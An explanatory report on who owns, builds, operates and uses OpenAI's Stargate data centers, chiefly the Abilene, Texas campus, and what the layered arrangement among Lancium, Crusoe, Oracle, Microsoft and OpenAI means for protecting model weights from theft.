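# Who builds, owns, operates and uses OpenAI's Stargate data centers, and what that means for security

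## What Stargate is and how a rented data center is divided into layers

Stargate is the program through which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, obtains very large data centers. A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with the power and cooling they need. OpenAI uses the Stargate sites to train its AI models and run them for customers, but it owns little of what it uses there. Other companies hold the land, construct the buildings, buy the chips and, at the first campus in Abilene, Texas, manage the servers. OpenAI pays for the computing capacity under multiyear contracts.

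OpenAI's most valuable software therefore sits on machines that other companies can access. What each company could do with that access depends on which part of the site it controls. The name Stargate doesn't reliably show who controls which part, because its meaning has changed several times since 2025.

### The joint venture and the name

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he was joined by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, an American software and cloud company. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI,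 Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Son was to be its chairman.

The announcement gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility" but defined neither phrase. Two paragraphs later, it said Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI would together "build and operate" the computing system, so it gave two different accounts of who would operate Stargate.

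The company behind the announcement is Stargate LLC, a Delaware joint venture whose ownership figures come from press reports. Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would in effect hold 40 percent, according to The Information's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*. His remarks implied that SoftBank would hold the same share. TechSpot reported a further $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX. Together, the four commitments total $52 billion, about half of the $100 billion that the partners said they would deploy immediately. The $100 billion also reportedly included projects already under way, and S&P Global (2025) named Abilene as one of them.

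Construction at Abilene began without the venture in June 2024, seven months before the White House event. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Stargate "has not invested in the site", as quoted in M.G. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl owned the site. Oracle had agreed to lease it for 15 years and rent the computing power to OpenAI.

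Later reports fit that finding. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors in June 2025 that "Stargate is not formed yet", according to AI News. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had described the venture as incorporated. Both can be true, because a registered company can exist without money, staff or projects. By July the venture had not closed a single data center deal, according to Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim*. In February 2026 The Decoder, citing a report in The Information based on three people involved, wrote that the venture had hired nobody and was developing no data centers. The partners had spent the year arguing over responsibilities and structure.

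SoftBank holds the Stargate trademark, but Wccftech noted that OpenAI also used the name for projects in Abilene and Denton, Texas, that did not involve SoftBank. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank jointly announced five more sites, three developed by Oracle and two through a partnership between SoftBank and OpenAI. Their statement, which SoftBank (2025) also published, called Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counted OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, toward the total, so SoftBank had evidently come to accept the wider use of the name.

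By April 2026 the *Financial Times* was reporting that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture for separate deals with individual suppliers. OpenAI described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. ("Compute" means computing power.) OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published that month, gave a milder account, describing Stargate as a long-term effort whose financing and partnerships "may evolve". OpenAI also announced that it had secured more than the 10 gigawatts it had promised by 2029. The industry measures data centers by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. "Secured" here means contracted or planned, and much of this capacity does not exist yet.

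OpenAI turned to renting data centers largely for financial reasons. It tried to build its own, The Decoder reports, but lenders would not back projects on that scale from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had capital spending of only $46 million, against purchase commitments of around $665 billion, most of them for rented data centers and chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. The label "Stargate" implies that OpenAI expects to use a site, but it doesn't identify the site's owner or operator, who vary from site to site.

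### The layers, from the land up

A rented data center can be divided into layers, each depending on those below it, and a different company can hold each layer.

The bottom layer is the land, and its owner decides who may build there and on what terms. Lockwood notes that at Abilene, Crusoe is building on a 1,000-acre campus owned by another company, Lancium. The next layer is power, which includes the grid connection, the substations and any generators on the site. Whoever controls the power supply can shut down every layer above it, even without being able to read any files. At the largest sites, supplying power is a major project in itself. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for a campus in Pike County, Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

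The building houses the computers and keeps them cool. Whoever controls the building can decide who enters, within the terms of the lease, and can stop the computers by turning off the cooling, because densely packed chips overheat quickly.

The chips are inside the building, mounted in servers that stand in tall racks. Their owner can remove them, replace them or rent them to someone else, and a technician with permission to handle them can pull out a drive or attach a device. This layer costs more than the building around it. Siegler quotes the *Financial Times* on Oracle's plan to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene, while the site's owners had raised $15 billion for the eight buildings. The company that owns the chips may not be the one that uses them. At a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according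 to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

The control plane is the software and management network that an operator uses to choose what the chips run and to start, configure, update and wipe servers. Whoever controls it can do all of this remotely, to thousands of machines at once. The cluster network is the fast internal network that lets thousands of chips work together on one model, and whoever runs it can block, redirect or potentially copy the data passing between them. The separate facility network runs the cooling, power, cameras and door locks. Someone who controls it could open a door or halt a pump but would not see any data on the servers. The company that runs the building will often run the facility network too, while the company that runs the servers runs the control plane and the cluster network.

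The top layer is the customer's software and data, which at Abilene means OpenAI's training software, data and models. OpenAI chooses what to run, which of its employees may log in, and what to encrypt.

Companies that control the lower layers can mostly just interrupt OpenAI's work. A landowner in a dispute or a power supplier with a broken transformer can delay it by weeks, but neither can copy a model through that role, because copying requires access to the servers or the networks between them. The building's landlord is an intermediate case. It has no password to the servers, but someone it lets in may get close enough to them to copy a model without one.

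### Builders, tenants, operators and customers

The companies at these sites fill six roles. One company can fill several of them, and its roles can differ from site to site.

| Role | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Designs and constructs the site, whether or not it keeps it | Crusoe at Abilene |
| Landlord | Owns the buildings and rents them out | The Crusoe-led venture at Abilene |
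| Building tenant | Leases the buildings from the landlord | Oracle at Abilene; OpenAI in Pike County |
| Facility operator | Runs power, cooling and the building itself | SB Energy in Pike County |
| Compute operator | Installs, manages and repairs the servers and their network | Oracle at Abilene |
| Compute customer | Runs its programs on the servers | OpenAI at Abilene |

One company can fill several roles. In Pike County, SB Energy is the builder, landlord and facility operator. It will "build, own and operate" the data center, which OpenAI has leased for 20 years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from the landlord's law firm.

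Industry language is looser than the table, and "tenant" can mean two things. In property law, a tenant is whoever leases the building. In cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over a network, a tenant is a customer whose programs run on the provider's machines. A "multi-tenant" system is one that several customers share, and a single-tenant cluster is a group of linked servers that the provider reserves for one compute customer. At Abilene, Oracle is the tenant in the property sense and OpenAI is the tenant in the cloud sense, so "the tenant at Abilene" could refer to either company. OpenAI can also be a tenant in the property sense. w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* calls it an "anchor tenant" at a site in Milam County, Texas, because it has agreed to lease the buildings.

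The term "operator" is even more ambiguous. S&P Global wrote in January 2025 that Oracle would operate Abilene, which makes sense if the word refers to the computers. A year later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had chosen SB Energy to "build and operate" the Milam County site. But Tom's Hardware, summarizing the *Financial Times*, describes a settlement over an unnamed data center in Texas under which SoftBank became the owner and developer, and OpenAI, which would hold a long lease, was to "design and operate" it. SoftBank's ownership suggests that this is Milam County rather than Abilene. If so, SB Energy and OpenAI are both described as operating the same site. The two accounts could both be true if SB Energy runs the power and cooling and OpenAI is responsible for the computers, but neither account states this. The difference matters for security because a facility operator looks after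 pumps and doors, while a compute operator may have administrative access to the servers.

### Model weights and the limits of the customer's control

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI data center is a trained model's weights, a file of numbers that contains nearly everything the training money paid for. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT turns text into more text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out close to random. During training, a program compares the model's output with the desired result and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times.

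Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, though they still need chips and supporting software to run it. Both cost far less than training did. The file is also small relative to its value. A trillion weights at one byte each would fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A rival company might want the weights to avoid years of expense, and a government might want them for its intelligence services or its own AI industry. Criminals would have a further reason to want them, because OpenAI can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts only when people use a model through its service. Whoever holds a stolen copy can also train it further until it no longer refuses anything.

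This is a practical concern at Abilene, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, its most capable model when it appeared in April 2026. During training, the model's weights were in the memory of servers that Oracle managed, inside a building that neither Oracle nor OpenAI owned. Encryption protects weights well on a disk or in transit over a network, but less well in use, because a chip has to calculate with the unencrypted numbers. Some newer processors can shield data in memory even from the server's administrator, which is called confidential computing. This protects weights in use better, but the customer must then trust the chip's design and the checks that confirm the protection is on.

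So OpenAI can secure its own layer perfectly and still lose the weights through a layer that another company controls. An intruder in the control plane might load altered software onto a server before OpenAI's programs start, and those programs could have no reliable way to detect it. OpenAI's own layer also carries risk. An OpenAI researcher's stolen password may be an easier way in than a bribed technician, and a large cloud company may guard its servers better than a younger firm could guard its own.

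Cloud providers handle this divided control through an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider agrees to secure what it runs, typically the buildings, hardware, networks and control plane, and the customer agrees to secure its own accounts, passwords, settings, software and data. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare servers has to maintain the operating system, while one that buys a managed database service leaves that to the provider. If the provider leases its building, the landlord's duties are in a separate contract, which the cloud customer may never have signed or seen. These agreements settle who must do the work and who pays when it goes wrong, but a customer that wins damages from a provider still can't undo the copying of its model weights.

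## Who owns the land and buildings at Abilene, and what a landlord can do

Three contracts separate OpenAI from the land under its computers at Abilene. Lancium leases land to Crusoe, a venture of Crusoe and its investors leases the buildings to Oracle, and Oracle sells computing power to OpenAI. Oracle is the only one of these companies known to have a contract with OpenAI for the site. Banks have also lent billions of dollars to the companies lower in this chain of contracts.

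### The land and the ground lease

Lancium is an energy technology company that prepares large sites for data centers. The city of Abilene annexed more than 800 acres for Lancium's campus in 2021, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry, *Lancium*. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) calls Lancium the "owner and master developer" of the campus. By March 2025 Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation there and was building a 1-gigawatt one. Lancium's role "begins and ends" with land and power infrastructure, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), an article based on an interview with the company's chief executive.

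Crusoe's lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) negotiated what they called a "complex ground lease" for the site. Under a ground lease, a company rents land long-term, often for several decades, and puts up its own buildings. It owns them until the lease ends, when they normally pass to the landowner. Lancium therefore collects rent now and may eventually own the buildings. Neither the rent nor the length of the lease appears to be public.

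A ground lease can also give the landowner a say in who uses the site. In May 2025 the Texas Tech University System leased land to a company called Fermi for another AI campus. That lease (Law Insider, *Ground Lease Agreement*, 2025) has separate exhibits for restricted uses, permitted subtenants and sublease conditions. If the Abilene ground lease has similar terms, Lancium could object to some future occupants.

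Lancium has its own lenders. It borrowed $600 million in October 2025 to develop its campuses, starting with Abilene, in a deal that the bank Santander underwrote (Wilson, 2025, *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development*). It also has business at Abilene that doesn't involve OpenAI, as Crusoe is constructing two more buildings there for Microsoft on land that Lancium bought in 2025. The developers first planned this expansion for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). Microsoft's contractors will therefore have legitimate reasons to be close to the Stargate buildings.

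### The venture that owns the buildings

In July 2024 Crusoe announced that it would "own and develop" the data center itself (Crusoe, 2024). In October it announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a new investment and advisory firm, to pay for the first two buildings (Crusoe, 2024). The partners called the deal a "forward takeout", in which investors commit in advance to buy all or most of a project once the developer finishes it. The developer gets its money back and can start building elsewhere.

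The October announcement named only Blue Owl's funds and Primary as sponsors of the first two buildings. Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase of six more buildings in May 2025 and listed Crusoe as a sponsor alongside Blue Owl's funds and Primary. Crusoe may therefore own a larger share of the later buildings than of the first two, but the partners' percentages don't appear to be public. Primary's share of the money is comparatively small, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Primary mainly brought the developer, tenant, investors and lenders together.

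The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a state construction filing, listed Crusoe Energy Systems as the owner of Building 3 in February 2025. By April, the department listed a different owner for Building 7, "Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC", whose Denver address Crusoe also uses. The name suggests that one holding company owns Buildings 3 to 8. Developers commonly use such companies to keep each project's debts separate from the rest of their business.

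The financing came in two rounds:

| | First phase | Second phase | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | October 2024 | May 2025 | |
| Start of construction | June 2024 | March 2025 | |
| Buildings | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total financing | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15 billion |
| Loans led by JPMorgan Chase | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Remainder | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.6 billion |

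The first-phase figures come from *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. The second-phase figures come from Bisnow. Other accounts differ slightly. The *Financial Times*, which Siegler quotes, put the two loans at $9.6 billion and the cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl at about $5 billion. On any of these figures, lenders supplied close to two-thirds of the money. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* reports that JPMorgan led a consortium for the larger loan, so several lenders probably have a claim on the buildings.

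Crusoe is both the builder and a part-owner. It earns money from construction and controls who works on the site until it hands over each building. Its ownership stake also gives it a share of Oracle's rent and a landlord's rights for as long as it holds that stake. The first two buildings went live in September 2025, so Oracle has occupied them while Crusoe was still building the others. Crusoe aimed to have all eight powered by mid-2026, although the state filing for Building 7 gave an expected completion date of December 21, 2026.

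The venture seems to have paid for the interiors as well as the shells. A separate Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing covers a $384 million fit-out of offices and a data hall inside Building 8. The work is labeled a "tenant improvement", but according to the filing, the tenant is not funding it. The venture therefore appears to own the data hall, while Oracle supplies the servers in it.

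Oracle's landlord may change before its lease ends. Crusoe forecast $18 billion in proceeds by 2030 from selling stakes in its data centers, according to a report in The Information quoted in Futuriom's *Crusoe* (2025). A sale normally leaves the tenant's lease in force, but it gives the landlord's keys and rights of entry to a buyer the tenant may not have chosen.

### Oracle's lease

The trade press identified the campus's tenant as Oracle, which leased it for 15 years. The venture's announcements don't name Oracle. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) describes the campus as "100% long-term leased to a Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant" (a hyperscaler is a very large cloud company). Oracle gets the use of eight buildings, with 32 data halls, without financing their construction. In return, the venture gets long-term rent from a large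 company, which made it possible to borrow so much even though the developer, Crusoe, had never built anything close to this size.

OpenAI is probably Oracle's customer for computing power rather than its subtenant, because neither the *Financial Times* nor The Information mentioned space in the buildings when they reported what OpenAI would rent from Oracle. Siegler, however, wrote that Oracle was "sub-leasing" the site to OpenAI. A subtenant normally has a legal right to occupy part of a building, which a customer for computing power lacks unless its contract grants it.

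The site's intended customer has also changed, while Crusoe has remained the landlord. Siegler recalls that Elon Musk's xAI was going to use Abilene through Oracle until it withdrew from the deal in 2024, and Microsoft later decided not to take the capacity on OpenAI's behalf.

### Whether Crusoe also runs the power and cooling

Crusoe may have left each building at handover, as builders normally do, or stayed on as facility operator, with technicians going inside every day. Its October 2024 announcement described the first two buildings as "designed, built, and operated by Crusoe", and its law firm Paul Hastings (2024) wrote "managed" instead of "operated", but both were describing a plan. A year later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) reported that Crusoe "is operating" the complex for OpenAI and Oracle. By then the first phase had been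 running on Oracle's cloud for about three weeks, going by Crusoe's (2025) announcement.

The evidence is clearest for the gas plant. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reports that a consulting firm working with Crusoe applied for a permit for ten gas turbines to supply the site. The permit later went to a new holder. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), an environmental consultant's filing with the Texas regulator, says the facility passed from Abilene DC 1, LLC to the "Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association" on June 24, 2025. The association's responsible official, who answers to the regulator for the permit, was a general counsel with a Crusoe email address. A safety director at Crusoe signed the forms.

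A master association is usually a body through which owners of neighboring buildings hold and maintain shared property. The plant may therefore belong jointly to the companies that own the eight buildings, with Crusoe's staff managing it for them. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the association as the sole owner of an operating 360-megawatt plant. Crusoe also took legal advice from Husch Blackwell on selling "private access energy to the data center tenants", which implies that the landlord's side sells some electricity to Oracle.

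It is less clear how much Oracle depends on the plant. The permit application described "primary and backup power", but Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines would provide only backup power (*This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*). The site also has permits for 62 diesel generators.

Job postings support the view that Crusoe has stayed on the site, though they are weaker evidence than the permit. Crusoe's *Operations & Maintenance Technician II* (2026), from January, advertised a job in Abilene and referred to "our power facility". The duties include maintaining a kind of steam equipment that the Stargate turbines don't use, so the job may be at the plant Crusoe plans for Microsoft's buildings. Crusoe's *Workplace Site Lead* sought someone to oversee facilities, vendors and visits at "our flagship data center in Abilene". That person would look after Crusoe's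 own employees and guests, and might have no role in the data halls.

Who maintains the cooling is the least certain part. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said in a Madrona interview, *The Infrastructure of Intelligence*, that chillers around the edge of each building cool about a million gallons of water, which circulates to the racks and back. Crusoe designed the system, but the only sign that it still maintains it is the general references to Crusoe "operating" the site. At a newer campus in Childress County, Texas, Lancium will manage the energy infrastructure and Crusoe will "design, build, and operate" the site, according to EnergyCapital. Abilene most likely follows the same division, which would make Crusoe the facility operator there, but Oracle could have taken over the cooling of buildings it already occupies.

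### What landlords and lenders can usually do

The Abilene lease doesn't appear to be public. What follows is general practice in American commercial property, and Oracle may have negotiated something stricter.

A landlord normally gives up possession of a building during the lease but keeps a limited right to enter it. It can inspect the building and make repairs after giving notice, and it can enter without notice in an emergency such as a fire or a burst pipe. It can usually bring in insurers, lenders and possible buyers, and it often keeps keys. It also maintains whatever several buildings share, such as roads, water pipes and power lines. Data center tenants commonly limit these rights by requiring an escort or closing some rooms to the landlord except in an emergency. Some landlords also provide the guards and badge readers. Vantage Data Centers' *Shackelford County, Texas Data Center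 Campus Overview* (2025) advertises both for a campus about 14 miles from Abilene.

Texas law lets a commercial landlord change the locks on a tenant that is behind on rent. It also gives the landlord a lien, or legal claim, on the tenant's property in the building, which could in principle include servers. Large tenants and the banks that finance their equipment usually insist that the landlord waive the lien, and Oracle would have had good reason to ask for this.

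Many long leases of whole buildings are "triple-net": the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. In the strictest form the tenant also arranges the repairs, so the landlord has little reason to go inside. Whether Abilene has such a lease is unknown. Even if it does, Oracle could pay for maintenance and hire Crusoe to carry it out, so the clause alone would not establish whose technicians do the repairs.

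A lender may inspect a building but usually has no right to run it while the borrower pays on time. After a default it can demand the whole debt, collect the tenant's rent directly, ask a court to appoint a receiver to manage the building, or foreclose and sell it. Foreclosure can end a lease that ranks below the mortgage, so major tenants ask for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises that it or any buyer will honor the lease as long as the tenant keeps paying. Lancium could in principle also end the ground lease if the venture broke its terms. Banks that lend on buildings on leased land normally require the landowner to notify them of a breach and give them time to fix it.

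None of these remedies normally gives a bank any right to data on a tenant's servers. But a default could bring in a receiver and a new maintenance company, whose staff would need access to the site before Oracle knew much about them.

### Whether a landlord matters for model weights

There is a reasonable case for leaving the landlord out of the security analysis. It has no password to the servers, and under an ordinary lease it has little reason to enter the rooms that hold them. A maintenance worker who did slip into a data hall would have to pick out the right rack among long rows of similar ones, in a building designed for about 50,000 chips, and Oracle or OpenAI may have encrypted the drives. The landlord also needs Oracle's rent to repay its loans, so it would lose a great deal if someone traced a theft to its staff.

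This argument works best where the building and the computers are clearly separate, and they are less separate at Abilene than in older data centers. In an air-cooled hall, the landlord's machines blow cold air into the room, and nobody from the landlord has to touch a rack. Abilene's chips are liquid-cooled, with pipes running into the racks. A heat exchanger usually separates the building's water from the liquid that reaches the chips, and Crusoe's responsibility may end there. But a leak near a rack could still bring a cooling technician within reach of the servers.

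Crusoe also built much of the equipment around the racks. Lochmiller told Madrona that the company assembles switchgear, battery backup units and the enclosures that contain the racks' hot exhaust air off site, then installs them in large blocks. About 7,000 people were working on the campus every day. Someone who tampered with a block before Oracle moved in could leave a device near the servers without needing permission to enter the finished hall. The device might record what technicians did, or measure power use and reveal when OpenAI was training a model, but it couldn't copy the weights by itself. To get the weights, the thief would still have to reach a server or a cable carrying unencrypted data.

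Crusoe's staff would also know more about the servers than a typical landlord's, because Crusoe also runs a cloud business that rents out AI chips. That knowledge should help them look after the site, but it would also make a dishonest employee more dangerous. Crusoe's shareholders are a smaller concern. Bloomberg reported that Mubadala Capital, part of an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, helped lead a $1.38 billion investment in Crusoe in October 2025. At the reported valuation, that round's investors together bought less than 14 percent of the company, and owning shares doesn't entitle anyone to enter a data hall.

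So theft by the landlord itself is less of a concern than its workers, who have good reasons to be near the machines. They might let in an accomplice or cut the power to a camera at a critical moment. Oracle can reduce this risk by escorting the workers, inspecting the equipment they install before it goes in, and changing the locks at handover. The lease has to allow these precautions, and OpenAI depends on Oracle having asked for them.

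## Who operates Abilene: Oracle's part and OpenAI's

Oracle runs the computers at Abilene, and OpenAI decides what to run on them. Oracle buys and installs the Nvidia chips, manages them as part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), and sells the computing power to OpenAI. Some published descriptions seem to contradict this, mainly because people use "operate" for different jobs.

### What Oracle does

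Chips are Oracle's largest expense at the site. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would buy about 400,000 GB200s for $40 billion, but that figure is probably wrong or loosely worded. Each GB200 combines one conventional processor with two graphics processors, or GPUs, which do most of the calculation in AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025). An order of 400,000 GB200s would contain 800,000 GPUs. But Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 GPUs per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which comes to 400,000 GPUs for the whole campus, or 200,000 GB200s.

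Oracle's deliveries fit the lower figure. Oracle co-CEO Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before (quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Over the two quarters, Oracle delivered about 200,000 GPUs and went from two working buildings to six, so each new building received about 50,000. The newspaper's sources may have been counting GPUs and calling them GB200s. The price is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion.

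Oracle began delivering racks of these chips in June 2025, according to Crusoe. By the end of September, OpenAI was using the campus for early training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). In a fact sheet dated September 23, 2025, Oracle (2025) described the campus as "already up and running" on OCI and listed Crusoe as its development partner. Oracle had marked the fact sheet "Confidential – Oracle Internal", but it is on the website of Jodey Arrington, the congressman whose district includes Abilene. The document mostly lists local benefits, but it is better evidence of how Oracle divides the roles than of those benefits. For example, its forecast of nearly 1,700 permanent jobs included a 600-megawatt expansion that Oracle and OpenAI later dropped.

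Oracle's recruitment is more direct evidence that it runs the machines. In early 2025 Data Center Dynamics found Oracle advertising for a senior manager of data center operations, three site leads and an engineer to test new equipment before it went into service. Oracle also had at least 35 openings for technicians, additional openings for night technicians, and one for a physical security manager. Applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles of the site. If Oracle were leasing the buildings only to pass them on to OpenAI, it would have little need for night technicians. But the job titles don't show whether Oracle's staff also look after the cooling, so Crusoe could still be the facility operator.

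Because Oracle owns the chips, it decides what happens to them when OpenAI's contract ends. Magouyrk said Oracle had renewed or resold all the GPU capacity that came up for renewal across its cloud that quarter, at prices 20 percent higher, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Servers that OpenAI uses today could therefore go to another customer later. Oracle would normally wipe the drives first, and OpenAI would have to trust it to do so properly. OpenAI can rely less on that wipe by encrypting everything it stores and destroying the keys when it leaves.

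Oracle doesn't always own the chips it operates. Magouyrk also mentioned "bring your own hardware" contracts, under which a customer or another company pays for the machines. Abilene doesn't seem to use this arrangement, since Epoch AI still listed Oracle as the owner of the chips there in November 2026.

### Why several companies appear to be the operator

OpenAI's launch announcement gave it "operational responsibility" for Stargate. Shortly afterward, Data Center Dynamics concluded that Abilene "appears to be run by Oracle". Bloomberg wrote in October 2025 that Crusoe was operating the complex. In June 2026 an Oracle executive, Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, called it "Oracle's data center in Abilene". Each description is accurate for one meaning of "operate":

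| Description | Date | The sense in which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has "operational responsibility" | January 2025 | OpenAI plans the wider program and chooses sites and suppliers |
| Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI "build and operate" the computing system | January 2025 | Nvidia supplies the chips, Oracle runs the servers and OpenAI runs its programs on them |
| The site "appears to be run by Oracle" | Early 2025 | Oracle employs the technicians and manages the servers |
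| Crusoe "is operating" the complex | October 2025 | Crusoe runs the power plant and probably the cooling |
| "Oracle's data center in Abilene" | June 2026 | Oracle holds the lease and answers for the site in public |

"Operational responsibility" is the hardest phrase to apply to Abilene. OpenAI used it when describing the lead partners of a new company that never owned or staffed anything at the site. OpenAI's next steps suggest it meant planning. Ten days after the launch, it invited proposals for land and power and asked architecture and engineering firms to show they were qualified to design sites. Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI was also hiring a data center sourcing manager and an infrastructure strategy manager for Stargate. Those employees would help find and plan sites, whereas Oracle was recruiting people to work on the machines.

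A company can call a building its own when it only rents it, so the phrase "Oracle's data center" doesn't establish that Oracle owns the buildings. When Souders responded to a news report about poor safety conditions on the construction site, he wrote about "our Abilene site" but also about "our partners' construction crews", and credited the partners with more than 14,000 safety inspections. Oracle was publicly answering for work that other companies' employees did and largely inspected. Security at the site could work the same way, with Oracle responsible to OpenAI for precautions that partly depend on Crusoe's staff and contractors.

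Sources also disagree about who runs the facility itself. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes Oracle as "operating the facilities" as part of its cloud, while Epoch AI calls Oracle "the chip owner rather than the facility operator". Epoch AI's description fits better with the evidence that Crusoe's staff manage the gas plant, but neither source specifies who maintains the cooling. Oracle's role in running the servers is much less in doubt.

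### The earlier plan to go through Microsoft

Oracle originally planned to sell Abilene's computing power to Microsoft, which would have passed it on to OpenAI. Microsoft was technically OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time. In June 2024, Oracle (2024) announced a way around that exclusivity: the companies would extend Microsoft's Azure AI platform to Oracle's cloud, OCI, to give OpenAI more capacity.

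Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle to lease Texas data center from cryptomining and AI firm Crusoe*, citing The Information, describes how this would have worked at Abilene. Crusoe would operate the data center and lease it to Oracle, which would install GPUs and rent the servers to Microsoft. Microsoft would then let OpenAI use them. The deal covered 100,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the number now planned for the campus.

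In its first Oracle deal, OpenAI ran Azure's infrastructure on Oracle's servers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*. With the same setup at Abilene, Oracle's software would probably have managed the physical servers, and Microsoft's would have managed the services OpenAI used on them. An intruder could then have attacked either company's systems.

OpenAI also said in 2024 that it would use Oracle's cloud (OCI) for inference and "other needs" but keep all pre-training of its frontier models on supercomputers built with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle Cloud*. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. OpenAI has since abandoned that plan. It trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and Magouyrk told investors that it trained GPT-6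 Astra there too.

Inference alone would have put model weights on Oracle's servers, because a server needs the weights to run the model. Training also puts unreleased models, training data and OpenAI's training software there. A thief who copied these could get a model months before its release and might learn how to train the next one.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position on the day Stargate launched but kept a right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. It also approved OpenAI's plans for additional capacity, mainly for research and training, according to a statement quoted by GeekWire. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal too, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again*. The first racks reached Abilene five months after the exclusivity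 ended, so OpenAI probably never used the campus through Azure.

*Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, March 2025) reported that the contract was believed to have moved from Microsoft to the Stargate venture. Later reporting, such as The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, doesn't support this, because the venture had no financial part in the site. Oracle had stayed in the chain of contracts after Microsoft left.

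This change helps OpenAI's security by removing one company whose administrators might access its work at Abilene. But Microsoft has run a large cloud for many years, and as Oracle's direct customer it would have had the expertise and bargaining power to demand good security. OpenAI now has to negotiate security terms itself and check that Oracle meets them.

Microsoft also still gets OpenAI's models, even though it was removed from Abilene. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it still had rights to use the models in its own products. It also said that OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software can use the models, would continue to run only on Azure. Microsoft says that under a later agreement, OpenAI's products still go to Azure first, with some exceptions. So when OpenAI releases a model trained at Abilene, it normally has to copy the model to Microsoft's data centers.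 Security at Abilene matters most before release, when there may be few copies of the weights elsewhere.

### What OpenAI does

OpenAI probably influenced the computing system more than the buildings. Crusoe was already constructing the first two buildings when OpenAI announced Stargate, and had begun them for a project with Microsoft as the planned intermediary. But OpenAI said in the launch announcement that it would work closely with Oracle and Nvidia on the computers. OpenAI knows how many chips it wants to use on one model and how quickly they need to exchange data, and both affect the choice of network and storage.

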